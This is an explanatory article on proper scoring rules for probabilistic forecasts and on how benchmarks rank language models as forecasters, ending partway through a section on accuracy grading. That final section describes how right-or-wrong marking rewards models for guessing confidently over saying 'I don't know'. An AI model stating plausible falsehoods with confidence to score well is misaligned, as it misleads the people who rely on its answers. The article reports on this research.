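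Suppose two forecasters are calibrated. The first says 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.1 on the rest, and the second says 0.7 on half and 0.3 on the rest. The first can imitate the second by changing each 0.9 to 0.7 with probability 0.75 and to 0.3 otherwise, and each 0.1 to 0.3 with probability 0.75 and to 0.7 otherwise. Three quarters of the resulting 0.7s used to be 0.9s, so the event happens on $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=70\%$ of them, the same as for the second forecaster's 0.7s.

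Bröcker describes how a real forecaster could do this. Suppose the forecaster has a long archive of a rival's forecasts but can't see today's. They find the past days when their own forecast was the same as it is today, and pick one of the rival's forecasts from those days at random. Forecasts made this way are related to the outcomes in the same way as the rival's, so they have the same expected score.

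Under a proper scoring rule, an imitation of a forecaster cannot have a lower expected loss than the original. Suppose that when the imitation says 0.7, the original forecast was 0.9 three times in four and 0.1 once in four. An honest forecaster's expected loss is a concave function of the forecast probability, so the loss at 0.7 is at least the weighted average of the losses at 0.9 and 0.1. The expected losses of the imitation and the original are 0.21 and 0.09 for the Brier score, 0.61 and 0.33 for log loss, and 0.30 and 0.10 for 0-1 loss. Absolute error gives the same order, since its expected value is twice the expected Brier score for both forecasters.

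The condition is also necessary. In *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, Krüger and Ziegel (2018) prove that one calibrated forecaster scores at least as well as another under every proper score exactly when the first one's forecasts are larger in "convex order". That is, the average of any upward-curving function of the forecasts is at least as high for the first forecaster as for the second. For yes-or-no questions with finitely many forecast values, their theorem is the same as DeGroot and Fienberg's. So if neither of two calibrated forecasters could imitate the other, each scores better than the other under some proper score.

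The condition holds when one forecaster knows everything that another knows and both give the correct probability for what they know. The better-informed forecaster then does at least as well on average under any proper score, as Friday's forecast for Saturday should when compared with Monday's. Krüger and Ziegel show that the better forecaster need not know everything the other does. If a quantity is the sum of four independent parts with the same distribution, someone who has seen the first two will predict it better than someone who has seen only the third, although each knows something the other does not.

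Bröcker points out that a better-informed forecaster can still score worse than a less-informed one if their probabilities are miscalibrated enough. Waghmare and Ziegel add that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so evaluators have to choose a score that suits their purpose.

### The generalist and the specialist

Two calibrated forecasters answer the same questions, half of which come out yes. The generalist always says 0.7 or 0.3. The specialist says 0 or 1, always correctly, on 30% of the questions and 0.5 on the rest.

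| | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 65% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.175 |
| Log loss | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The generalist has the better accuracy, but the specialist does better on every other score. For a calibrated forecaster, accuracy is one half plus the average distance of the forecasts from one half, while the Brier score is one quarter minus the average squared distance. The generalist's forecasts are all 0.2 away from one half. The specialist's are 0.5 away on 30% of the questions and equal to one half on the rest. The specialist has a smaller average distance (0.15 against 0.2) but a larger average squared distance (0.075 against 0.04), because squaring gives more weight to large distances.

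The accuracy gap can be even wider. A specialist who is certain on only 20% of the questions has an accuracy of 60% and a Brier score of 0.20, which is still better than the generalist's 0.21.

Which forecaster to choose depends on the costs of the people using the forecasts. The generalist is better only for people with a cost proportion between 3/7 and 4/7, for whom one kind of mistake is at most a third worse than the other. For everyone else the specialist is at least as good. Accuracy measures performance only at a cost proportion of 1/2, the middle of the range where the generalist is better. Someone with a cost proportion of 0.05 would act on every question the generalist answers, because the generalist never forecasts below 0.3, and would lose 0.025 per question on average. With the specialist they could safely do nothing on the 15% of questions where the forecast is 0, and would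 lose 0.0175.

### Murphy's decomposition

Calibration and resolution make other disagreements easier to understand, and in 1973 Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score contains both. Group the questions by forecast. Group $k$ has $n_k$ questions with the forecast $p_k$, and a share $o_k$ of them come out yes. If $b$ is the base rate over all $n$ questions, then

$$\text{Brier score}=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_k n_k(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_k n_k(o_k-b)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{b(1-b)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

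The average loss within a group is $(p_k-o_k)^2+o_k(1-o_k)$, by the same algebra that shows the Brier score to be proper. Averaged over the groups, $o_k(1-o_k)$ equals $b(1-b)$ minus the resolution, which is the variance of the group frequencies around the base rate. For Kolassa's 64 forecasts the sum is $0.0115-0.0613+0.2490=0.1992$. The calibration term is $0.0115$, so the forecasts' poor calibration at 0 and 1 accounts for only a small part of the score.

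Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so it cancels when comparing two forecasters who answer the same questions, but not when they answer different ones. In an example from Hoessly, a biased model of osteoporosis has a better median Brier score (0.064) than a perfect model of smoking (0.168).

The decomposition also explains the earlier case in which two forecasters have the same knowledge, but one honestly says 70% and the other says 90%. Half of the questions come out yes, and the answer both forecasters favor is correct 70% of the time. The honest one gives yes a probability of 0.7 or 0.3, and the exaggerator gives it 0.9 or 0.1.

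| | Honest forecaster | Exaggerator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| – calibration error | 0 | 0.04 |
| – resolution | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| – uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The exaggerator's calibration error exactly cancels the resolution, so the Brier score is no better than that of someone who says 50% every time. Accuracy is the same for both forecasters because exaggeration never moves a forecast across one half. In the decomposition for the 0-1 loss, a group adds to the calibration error only if its forecast and its frequency are on opposite sides of one half, so exaggeration does not increase that error.

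For a group with frequency $o$ and forecast $p$, the earlier formula for expected absolute error can take the form

$$2o(1-o)+(p-o)(1-2o).$$

The last term is the effect of miscalibration, and unlike a calibration error it can be negative. With $o=0.7$ and $p=0.9$ it is $-0.08$. This effect can be large enough for mean absolute error to rank a less accurate forecaster ahead of a more accurate one. A forecaster who is right 70% of the time and always claims certainty has a mean absolute error of 0.30, while a calibrated forecaster who is right 81% of the time and always claims 81% confidence has 0.31. The Brier score ranks them the other way, at 0.30 and 0.15 respectively.

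Bröcker extends the decomposition to every strictly proper score, and others have extended it to forecasts of quantities. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, use it to compare two standard models that forecast how much the price of a stock-market future will vary from day to day. Over 14 years, the HAR model, which uses prices from within each trading day, scored much better than the GARCH model (1.775 against 2.522, where lower is better), but a standard test of calibration rejected HAR and not GARCH. HAR scored better despite its larger calibration error (0.034, against practically zero for GARCH) because its resolution was higher by 0.78.

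Dimitriadis and Puke worry about banking rules that rely on calibration tests. They compared three methods of forecasting the level that daily returns fall below only 1% of the time. The crudest, which takes this level directly from the past 250 trading days of returns, had the worst score but was the only one that the calibration test did not reject.

### Near-certain misses

The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper, but they measure calibration error differently. Suppose two forecasters answer the same 100 questions. The bold one puts 99.99% on one answer every time and is right on 97. The cautious one puts 95% on one answer every time and is right on 95.

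| | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% | 95% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.030 | 0.095 |
| Brier score | 0.030 | 0.048 |
| Log loss | 0.276 | 0.199 |

Only log loss ranks the cautious forecaster ahead of the bold one. Nearly all of the bold forecaster's log loss comes from the three misses, each of which adds 9.2 to the total. With two misses, the average would be 0.184 and the bold forecaster would win on every score. Each extra nine in "99.99%" would add 0.07 to the average log loss but barely change the Brier score, which is already close to its maximum of 1 on the three misses.

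If the bold forecaster had said 97%, the Brier score would have been 0.029 and the log loss 0.135. Overconfidence accounts for about half of the bold forecaster's log loss but only a thirtieth of the Brier score. An evaluator who cares mainly about what the forecaster knows could reasonably prefer the bold one, but someone about to bet heavily on those forecasts should not.

The Brier score and log loss can also disagree about forecasts that are far from certain. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, considers forecasters who miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions. If the true probability is 70%, forecasts of 50% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, but 50% has the better expected log loss. Machete proves that an overconfident forecast can be closer to the true probability than an underconfident one and still have a worse expected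 log loss. In this example, forecasts between about 86% and 90% have a better expected Brier score than 50% but a worse expected log loss.

A third strictly proper score, the spherical score, has the opposite tendency. It divides the probability given to the outcome by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, and higher is better. The spherical score ranks the 90% forecast ahead of the 50% one. Machete suggests choosing a score based on which error would do more harm. Water companies that underestimate the risk of a drought may run short, so log loss suits them. Overstating the chance of extreme inflation might start a rush to buy, so Machete recommends the spherical score for inflation forecasts.

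### Good rankings with bad probabilities

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example with two common classifiers, a naive Bayes model and a decision tree. Both were trained on the same data and then made forecasts for a separate set of cases, in which yes and no outcomes were about equally common.

| | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate at a threshold of one half | 0.510 | 0.375 |
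| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Average loss with thresholds set by rank | 0.188 | 0.248 |
| Average loss with the best possible thresholds | 0.095 | 0.209 |

The tree has a better error rate and Brier score than the naive Bayes model, which has a worse error rate than a coin flip and a worse Brier score than a constant 50% forecast. But the naive Bayes model has a better AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen yes case has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen no case. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it is unaffected by probabilities that are all too high or all too low.

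The next row shows how someone could benefit from that order. Each user ignores the probabilities and sets the threshold by position in the ranking, so a person with a cost proportion of 0.2 treats the lowest-ranked fifth of the cases as no and the rest as yes. Averaged over all cost proportions, the loss is then

$$\tfrac13-\tfrac14\,(2\,\text{AUC}-1)$$

when yes and no are equally common. This rule has its own weakness. Even a perfect ranking gives an average loss of 1/12, because people with extreme costs misclassify cases merely to fill their quota.

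### What recalibration changes

Recalibration keeps the order of the forecasts and corrects their values. A common method, isotonic regression, groups events with the same forecast and replaces that forecast with the proportion of them that happened. When a higher forecast has a lower proportion than its neighbour, the method merges the two groups. In Kolassa's data, 25% of the events with a forecast of 0 happened but only 19% of those with a forecast of 0.25, so both forecasts become 21%. The other forecasts become 45%, 75% and 88%.

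The correction lowers the Brier score from 0.199 to 0.188 and the log loss from infinity to 0.56. Accuracy stays at 72% if the original forecasts of one half count as no. The mean absolute error rises from 0.359 to 0.376 because the correction removes confidence that had been lowering the error.

The last row of the naive Bayes table is equivalent to the Brier score after the best recalibration of this kind. This recalibration lowers the naive Bayes model's loss by about 0.23 and the tree's by only 0.02 or 0.03, so the naive Bayes model ends up well ahead. It ranked low on the original Brier score mostly because it was poorly calibrated, which an engineer could fix.

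After recalibration, the honest forecaster and the exaggerator also have identical forecasts, and the bold forecaster beats the cautious one on every proper score. Recalibration doesn't change the comparison between the generalist and the specialist, because both are already calibrated and their forecasts differ because they know different things.

The figures of 0.095 and 0.209 are an optimistic limit, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say, because they hold only if corrections fitted to one set of data are perfect on the next. Isotonic regression overfits easily when data are scarce, and Platt scaling, which fits a single S-shaped curve, can then do better. If a correction is fitted to few or unrepresentative cases, it may make the probabilities worse.

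### How many questions it takes

With a limited number of questions, luck can reverse the order of two forecasters, and it affects accuracy more than the other scores. Two forecasters' accuracies differ only because of questions on which their forecasts fall on opposite sides of one half. Suppose they give different answers on 100 questions out of 1,000, and one of them is right on 60 of those. Its accuracy is 2 percentage points higher, and the other 900 questions provide no evidence about which is better. A fair coin flipped 100 times would give a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time.

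The standard test for such comparisons, McNemar's test, uses only those two counts. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examines the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference. Power depends on the number of questions, the gap in accuracy and how often the models agree. Researchers usually aim for 80%. By the usual approximation, detecting a gap of 2 points with that power takes about 1,950 questions if the models are both right or both wrong on 90% of them, and about 3,900 if they are both right or both wrong on 80%.

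An example shows how much more data accuracy needs than the Brier score to distinguish two forecasters. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. One forecaster always states the true probability. The other is off by a fixed amount, randomly too high or too low. The table gives the approximate number of questions each score needs for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between the forecasters at the 5% level.

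| Size of the miss | Accuracy gap | Brier gap | Questions needed with accuracy | Questions needed with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 6.7 points | 0.04 | 580 | 170 |
| 0.10 | 1.7 points | 0.01 | 4,700 | 690 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 points | 0.0025 | 37,700 | 2,760 |

When the miss is halved, telling the forecasters apart takes four times as many questions with the Brier score and about eight times as many with accuracy. The increase is larger for accuracy because a smaller miss pushes fewer forecasts across one half, and only on questions that were nearly coin flips. On a test of 100 questions with a miss of 0.10, the perfect forecaster would have the better Brier score about 86% of the time and the higher accuracy about 61% of the time, with accuracy tied about 9% of the time.

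Even the better scores need more questions than many forecasting tournaments have. A simulation on the forum LessWrong, *comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, compared the log scores of a perfect forecaster and a noisy one. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the result was significant less than half of the time. Real questions, unlike the simulated ones, are often not independent, which reduces the effective number further.

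The Brier figures in the table assume a paired comparison, in which both forecasters answer the same questions and the evaluator averages the differences between their scores on each question. Economists call the usual test of that average the Diebold-Mariano test. Pairing removes most of the luck that both forecasters share, such as an unlikely event that surprises everyone. If the two forecasters in the middle row had answered separate sets of questions, they would have needed about 4,500 questions each instead of 690 in common.

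Testing one part of the decomposition can detect a difference that testing the whole score does not. Dimitriadis and Puke compared professional economists' forecasts of US inflation with those of ordinary consumers. The professionals usually had better average scores, but the gap was typically not significant. Their resolution was significantly higher, while the two groups were about equally well calibrated. Including calibration therefore added noise to the total score but little difference between the groups.

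In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured how much a continuous score helps language model developers. They divided the spread of scores among models trained on different text by the random variation in a single model's score near the end of training. Across 30 tests, replacing accuracy and similar pass-or-fail measures with a form of log loss on the correct answer raised the average ratio from 10.0 to 31.5.

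Developers often train small models to decide which data to use for a large one, so Heineman and colleagues also checked whether the small models ranked in the same order as the large ones. When models were ranked by their average score over all the tests, 77% of pairs kept the same order with the usual measures and 84% did with log loss. On one set of hard mathematics problems, the figure rose from 51%, about what guessing would give, to 90%. The gains were largest on tasks that small models almost always fail, where accuracy hardly changes. Each measure was compared only with itself at a larger scale, so the order by log loss, though more stable, may not match the large models' order by accuracy.

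## Do the scores rank real forecasting models differently?

Most tests of language models as forecasters use questions from prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A contract's price serves as the traders' probability for the event, and the market later records the outcome. The models' scores are often so close that the choice of score, or luck, can change how the models rank.

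### One set of events, three rankings

Prophet Arena is a live test that adds 20 Kalshi events a day. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) used it to compare 23 models and model settings on 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025. About three quarters of the events were in sport. Every model received the same news reports and market prices and gave a probability for each possible result.

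Yang and colleagues scored the forecasts by Brier score, expected calibration error and the average return from betting $1 on every market. To calculate the calibration error, they sorted the forecasts into ten bands and averaged the gaps between the mean forecast and the frequency of "yes" in each band, giving fuller bands more weight. Each bet was on "yes" if the model's probability was above the market price and on "no" otherwise. A return of 1 means breaking even.

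| | Brier score | Calibration error | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 0.943 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | 0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | 0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 0.805 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.899 |

GPT-5 has the best Brier score and return, but Claude Sonnet 4 has the lowest calibration error. Grok 4 is second of the five models on the Brier score and fourth on return. Llama 4 Scout has the worst Brier score but is better calibrated than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The market prices have a better Brier score than four of the five models but the worst calibration error in the table.

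Most of these reversals come from very small differences. The 95% margin of error on each Brier score is 0.005 to 0.008, and the best three calibration errors are within 0.002 of each other. In the full list, the entries ranked second to seventh on the Brier score are all between 0.187 and 0.189. The margins of error describe each model separately, so a paired comparison on the same events could separate some models that look tied. Only Llama 4 Scout is clearly behind the other four on the Brier score.

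The return differs more fundamentally from the Brier score because it depends only on which side of the market price a forecast falls. In this it resembles accuracy with a threshold that changes between markets. Yang and colleagues give the example of an event with a true probability of 60% and a market price of 50 cents. A forecast of 45% has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 90%, at 0.26 against 0.33. But the 45% forecast leads to a bet on "no", which loses money on average, while the 90% forecast leads to a bet on "yes", which makes money on average.

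Returns are also noisy, because a winning $1 bet on a 5-cent contract pays $20 and a few such wins can decide the ranking. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked tenth on the Brier score but first on return, at 0.982 with a margin of 0.093. GPT-4o ranked sixteenth on the Brier score and second on return. Every model lost money on average.

The mix of questions affected the Brier score as much as the choice of model did. On an earlier set of 816 events, the five models scored between 0.179 and 0.230, a gap of 0.051. When Yang and colleagues cut the share of sports questions to a quarter, GPT-5's score fell by the same amount, from 0.179 to 0.128. The order of the five models stayed the same.

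### Accuracy against the Brier score

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) reports both accuracy and the Brier score for nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models forecast 216 resolved Polymarket questions, 106 of which came out yes. Each model forecast every question from its own knowledge and again after searching an archive of Reddit posts written before a cutoff. For most questions the cutoff was the archive's last day, 31 January 2026, and the median gap between the cutoff and the market's close was 23 days. The reported scores are averages over five runs.

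| Model | Accuracy, no search | Brier score, no search | Accuracy, with search | Brier score, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.5% | 0.214 | 71.1% | 0.184 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.1% | 0.250 | 60.0% | 0.230 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.6% | 0.234 | 72.8% | 0.179 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.1% | 0.245 | 65.9% | 0.218 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.7% | 0.256 | 51.2% | 0.318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.1% | 0.375 | 56.5% | 0.292 |
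| Qwen3-8B | 55.8% | 0.261 | 64.7% | 0.213 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.5% | 0.297 | 56.2% | 0.262 |
| Ministral-8B | 52.9% | 0.281 | 56.8% | 0.242 |

Accuracy and the Brier score order six of the 36 pairs among the nine models differently without search, and two with search. Llama-3.2-3B accounts for three of the six. It is slightly more accurate than Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Ministral-8B, but its Brier score of 0.375 is by far the worst of the nine without search, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25. The two reversals with search involve accuracy gaps of about one point or less, which is smaller than the variation between runs.

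Accuracy and the Brier score conflict most clearly over whether search helps Llama-3.1-8B. Searching lowered the model's accuracy from 66.1% to 60.0% but improved its Brier score from 0.250 to 0.230. Ye and colleagues counted 91 cases in which searching turned a right answer into a wrong one and 64 in which it did the reverse. They attribute the better Brier score to the model's caution in giving its wrong answers less extreme probabilities. For a developer who used only one of these scores, the choice of score would determine whether to keep search on.

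How much searching helps is less certain. Ye and colleagues kept only questions for which an AI judge, shown how the market had resolved, found strong evidence in the archive. This probably favors models that can search the archive.

The order can also change between tests. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, OpenForecaster-8B, to answer questions such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date. The model names one answer and gives the probability $q$ that the answer is right. A right answer scores $1-(1-q)^2$, a wrong one scores $-q^2$, and higher scores are better.

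Chandak and colleagues call this a Brier score, but it combines two things. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both cases reduce to

$$c-(q-c)^2.$$

The average is therefore the accuracy minus the ordinary Brier score of the stated confidence. A model that is right 30% of the time and always gives 30% confidence scores $0.30-0.21=0.09$, while one that is right 40% of the time and always gives 80% confidence scores $0.40-0.40=0$. The score is still proper because, for an answer with probability $u$ of being right and stated confidence $q$, the expected score is $2uq-q^2$, which is highest at $q=u$.

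On 302 questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster-8B had a better Brier score than even the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, but several larger models were more accurate. By the formula above, its stated confidence must have been better than theirs by enough to outweigh the accuracy gap. The order reversed on 86 questions with a fixed set of possible answers from FutureX, an outside test. OpenForecaster-8B was the most accurate model by a wide margin, but another model had a slightly better Brier score. With so few questions, the standard error of one model's accuracy is around 5 percentage points, so the reversal is weaker evidence than the wide margin suggests.

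The same formula can separate gains in accuracy from gains due to better confidence estimates. In a smaller experiment, training on open-ended questions raised the original model's accuracy from 19.3% to 22.4% and its score from −0.009 to 0.086. The extra correct answers account for 0.031 of the 0.095 gain in score, and better confidence estimates account for the other two thirds.

### What is a Brier score of 0.19 worth?

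GPT-5 scored 0.184 in Prophet Arena, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183 in a different test, Resolved Market Forecasting. The similarity means little, because the two models answered different questions, and GPT-5 saw news and market prices while Opus 4.1 saw only the question.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, built that second test from 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, half of which resolved after June 2025. On this later half they compared six models with a constant forecast equal to the share of questions that came out yes:

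| Forecaster | Brier score | Improvement on the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.210 | 0.006 |
| Base rate | 0.216 | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.234 | −0.018 |

(Sonnet 4.6 gave usable answers to fewer questions, for which the base rate scores 0.217.)

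All six models beat the Brier score of 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always saying 50%. They do less well against a forecaster who always predicts the base rate, the share of questions that resolved yes. Qwen2.5-7B scores worse than that forecaster, Qwen2.5-32B is statistically level with it, and the four Claude models reduce its error by only 11% to 15%. This baseline is slightly better than a real forecaster could expect to achieve, because Li and colleagues computed the base rate from the outcomes, which no one would know in advance.

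Poor calibration explains little of this modest result. Li and colleagues decompose Opus's score of 0.193 on the later questions into a calibration error of 0.012, minus a resolution of 0.034, plus an uncertainty of 0.215. Perfect recalibration would lower the score only to 0.181. Most of the remaining error comes from the models' limited ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones when given only the question.

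The two Opus models differ significantly when their scores are paired, even though their separate 95% intervals overlap, at 0.173 to 0.193 for Opus 4.1 and 0.181 to 0.203 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6, the newer model, scored worse by 0.009, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.017 for the paired difference. Nearly a third of that difference comes from 34 geopolitics questions, on which Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. A few surprising events could have produced much of the gap.

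Li and colleagues conclude that the type of question matters far more than the choice among leading models. Opus 4.1, for example, scored 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sport. But they don't give each category's base rate, and a raw Brier score is lower when outcomes are more lopsided. Some of the spread between categories may therefore reflect the questions rather than the models' skill.

Sonnet 4.6 could also have seen the outcomes of some later questions in training. Its training data ran to January 2026, and 480 of its 1,152 later questions resolved between Sonnet 4.5's cutoff in July 2025 and that date. It still did no better than Sonnet 4.5.

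### The trouble with KalshiBench

The starkest reported conflict between accuracy and the Brier score comes from KalshiBench. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) used it to test five models on 300 Kalshi questions, 40% of which resolved yes. The models' accuracy ranged only from 64% to 69%, but their Brier scores ranged from 0.227 to 0.433. Nel concluded that accuracy and calibration are largely separate, that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, and that only Claude Opus 4.5 scored better than always predicting the base rate.

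Nel's own tables suggest a problem with the scoring. The models had to answer yes or no, then give a number from 0 to 100 for their confidence that the answer is "yes". According to the next line of the instructions, a model that is 70% confident should be right about 70% of the time, so a model could easily take the number to mean confidence in whichever answer it had just given.

GPT-5.2 almost certainly reported its confidence in its answer rather than the probability of "yes". It answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions, and 196 of its answers were right, which gives the reported accuracy of 65.3%. But 299 of its 300 numbers were above 50%. If those numbers were probabilities of "yes", GPT-5.2 was predicting "yes" on every question but one. Only 121 of the events happened, so it would have been right on 122 questions, or 41%.

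Two of Nel's tables also conflict unless the number means confidence in the chosen answer. One lists an "accuracy" of 33.7% for GPT-5.2 on the 104 questions where its number was above 90%, but this figure is the share of those events that happened. In the other, GPT-5.2's answers were wrong only 27.7% of the time when its confidence was above 90%.

Four of the five models gave numbers that didn't match their yes-or-no answers. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, answered "yes" 96 times but gave 257 numbers above 50%. Claude Opus 4.5's numbers roughly matched its answers, with 109 yeses and 123 numbers above 50%.

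Nel's averages are detailed enough to estimate what the scores would have been under the other reading. Take a model's confidence $x$ to be its number or 100% minus its number, whichever is larger, and let $c$ be 1 if its yes-or-no answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The Brier score of that confidence is

$$\overline{(x-c)^2}=\overline{x^2}-2\,\overline{xc}+\overline{c},$$

where the bars are averages over questions. The last column of the table gives the estimates.

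| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Published Brier score | Estimated Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.227 | 0.22 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 0.347 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 0.346 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 0.433 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 0.339 | 0.22 |

The estimated scores span about 0.04 instead of 0.21. GPT-5.2 is no longer far behind, and DeepSeek-V3.2, the least accurate model, scores about the same as Claude Opus 4.5, the most accurate. The base rate scores 0.241 on these questions, so two models beat it and Kimi-K2 roughly matches it. Li and colleagues nevertheless cite KalshiBench as evidence that leading models are mostly worse than the base rate.

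The finding of overconfidence still holds, but in a milder form. Every model's average confidence was higher than its accuracy, by about 5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 for Qwen3-235B. The gap for Claude Opus 4.5 could be due to chance, since the standard error of an accuracy near 69% on 300 questions is 2.7 points. Accuracy and calibration still rank the models differently, as DeepSeek-V3.2's position shows. The three models that Nel ran with extended or enhanced reasoning were the most overconfident, but a comparison of five models from five companies cannot show that reasoning was the cause.

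The wording of the request can change a model's score substantially. In a Prophet Arena experiment on 100 events, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.165 when Yang and colleagues asked it for a probability. When they asked for a yes-or-no answer ten times and used the share of yeses as the forecast, its score was 0.239, hardly better than always saying 50%. They also asked separately for the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and combined the two, which improved calibration for four of five models. Asking both questions would have revealed the confusion in KalshiBench, because a model that answers 90% to both cannot be reporting the probabilities of the two outcomes.

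### The main contests in late 2026

ForecastBench and Metaculus run the best-known contests between AI systems and expert forecasters, and both use scores derived from strictly proper scoring rules. ForecastBench uses the Brier Index, which gives forecasters only a negligible incentive to exaggerate their confidence over hundreds of questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had reached parity with superforecasters. De Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that parity here means a difference too small to detect. He works with an AI forecasting company, and had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

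Good Judgment, a company that sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, disputes the announcement. In *Not So Fast*, it argues that some of ForecastBench's "market questions", such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered just by looking at climate data. It also suspects some systems of copying market prices, and points out that the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A low Brier score on questions with a public price may therefore be weak evidence of a system's own judgment. Comparing each system with the market price, as Prophet Arena does, would show whether the system adds anything.

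Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, uses a relative version of log loss. Its head-to-head score is based on 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that two sides gave to the actual outcome, so a score of 0 means they did equally well. Subtracting the opponent's score does not change a forecaster's incentive to be honest, because the forecaster cannot change the opponent's forecast.

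Each season Metaculus compares a team of its ten best bots (AI forecasting programs) with a team of ten professional forecasters, or Pros. The table gives the bots' average score per question. The scores for the first five seasons come from Metaculus, and the score for the last comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
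| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

On yes-or-no questions, a gap of 20 points means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, for example 0.57 instead of 0.70. A gap of 0.26 points means about 0.3% lower. The summer result is a statistical tie. Its p-value of 0.935 means that if the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by luck about 94% of the time. A tie does not prove the teams are equal. In spring, when Metaculus scored 297 questions, the interval still included a Pro lead of nearly 5 points.

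The result also depends on which bots are in the team. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots trailed the Pros by 12.08 points in the summer, so a typical bot is still far from expert level. In the individual ranking, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

AI systems have done better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to anyone. The bots that Metaculus entered finished 37th of 551 in summer 2025 and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. In August 2026, de Neufville reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. They held the top two when it ended in September, according to AFP, and no AI system had won the Cup before. Points add up over the season, and the leaders finished with several hundred, so a skilled bot that forecasts on every question has an advantage over an equally skilled person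 who skips some. The Pro comparison uses an average per question, so a team does not gain just by answering more questions.

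## What happens when models are trained or graded on accuracy?

Forecasting contests ask for probabilities, but most tests of language models ask for answers and mark each one right or wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this marking helps hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models state with confidence, to persist. A later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment on leading models.

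### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Right-or-wrong marking gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer to a question has probability $u$ of being right, answering earns $u$ points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering scores higher on average whenever $u$ is above zero. Even guessing a stranger's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

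This can change which model looks best. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right minus wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |

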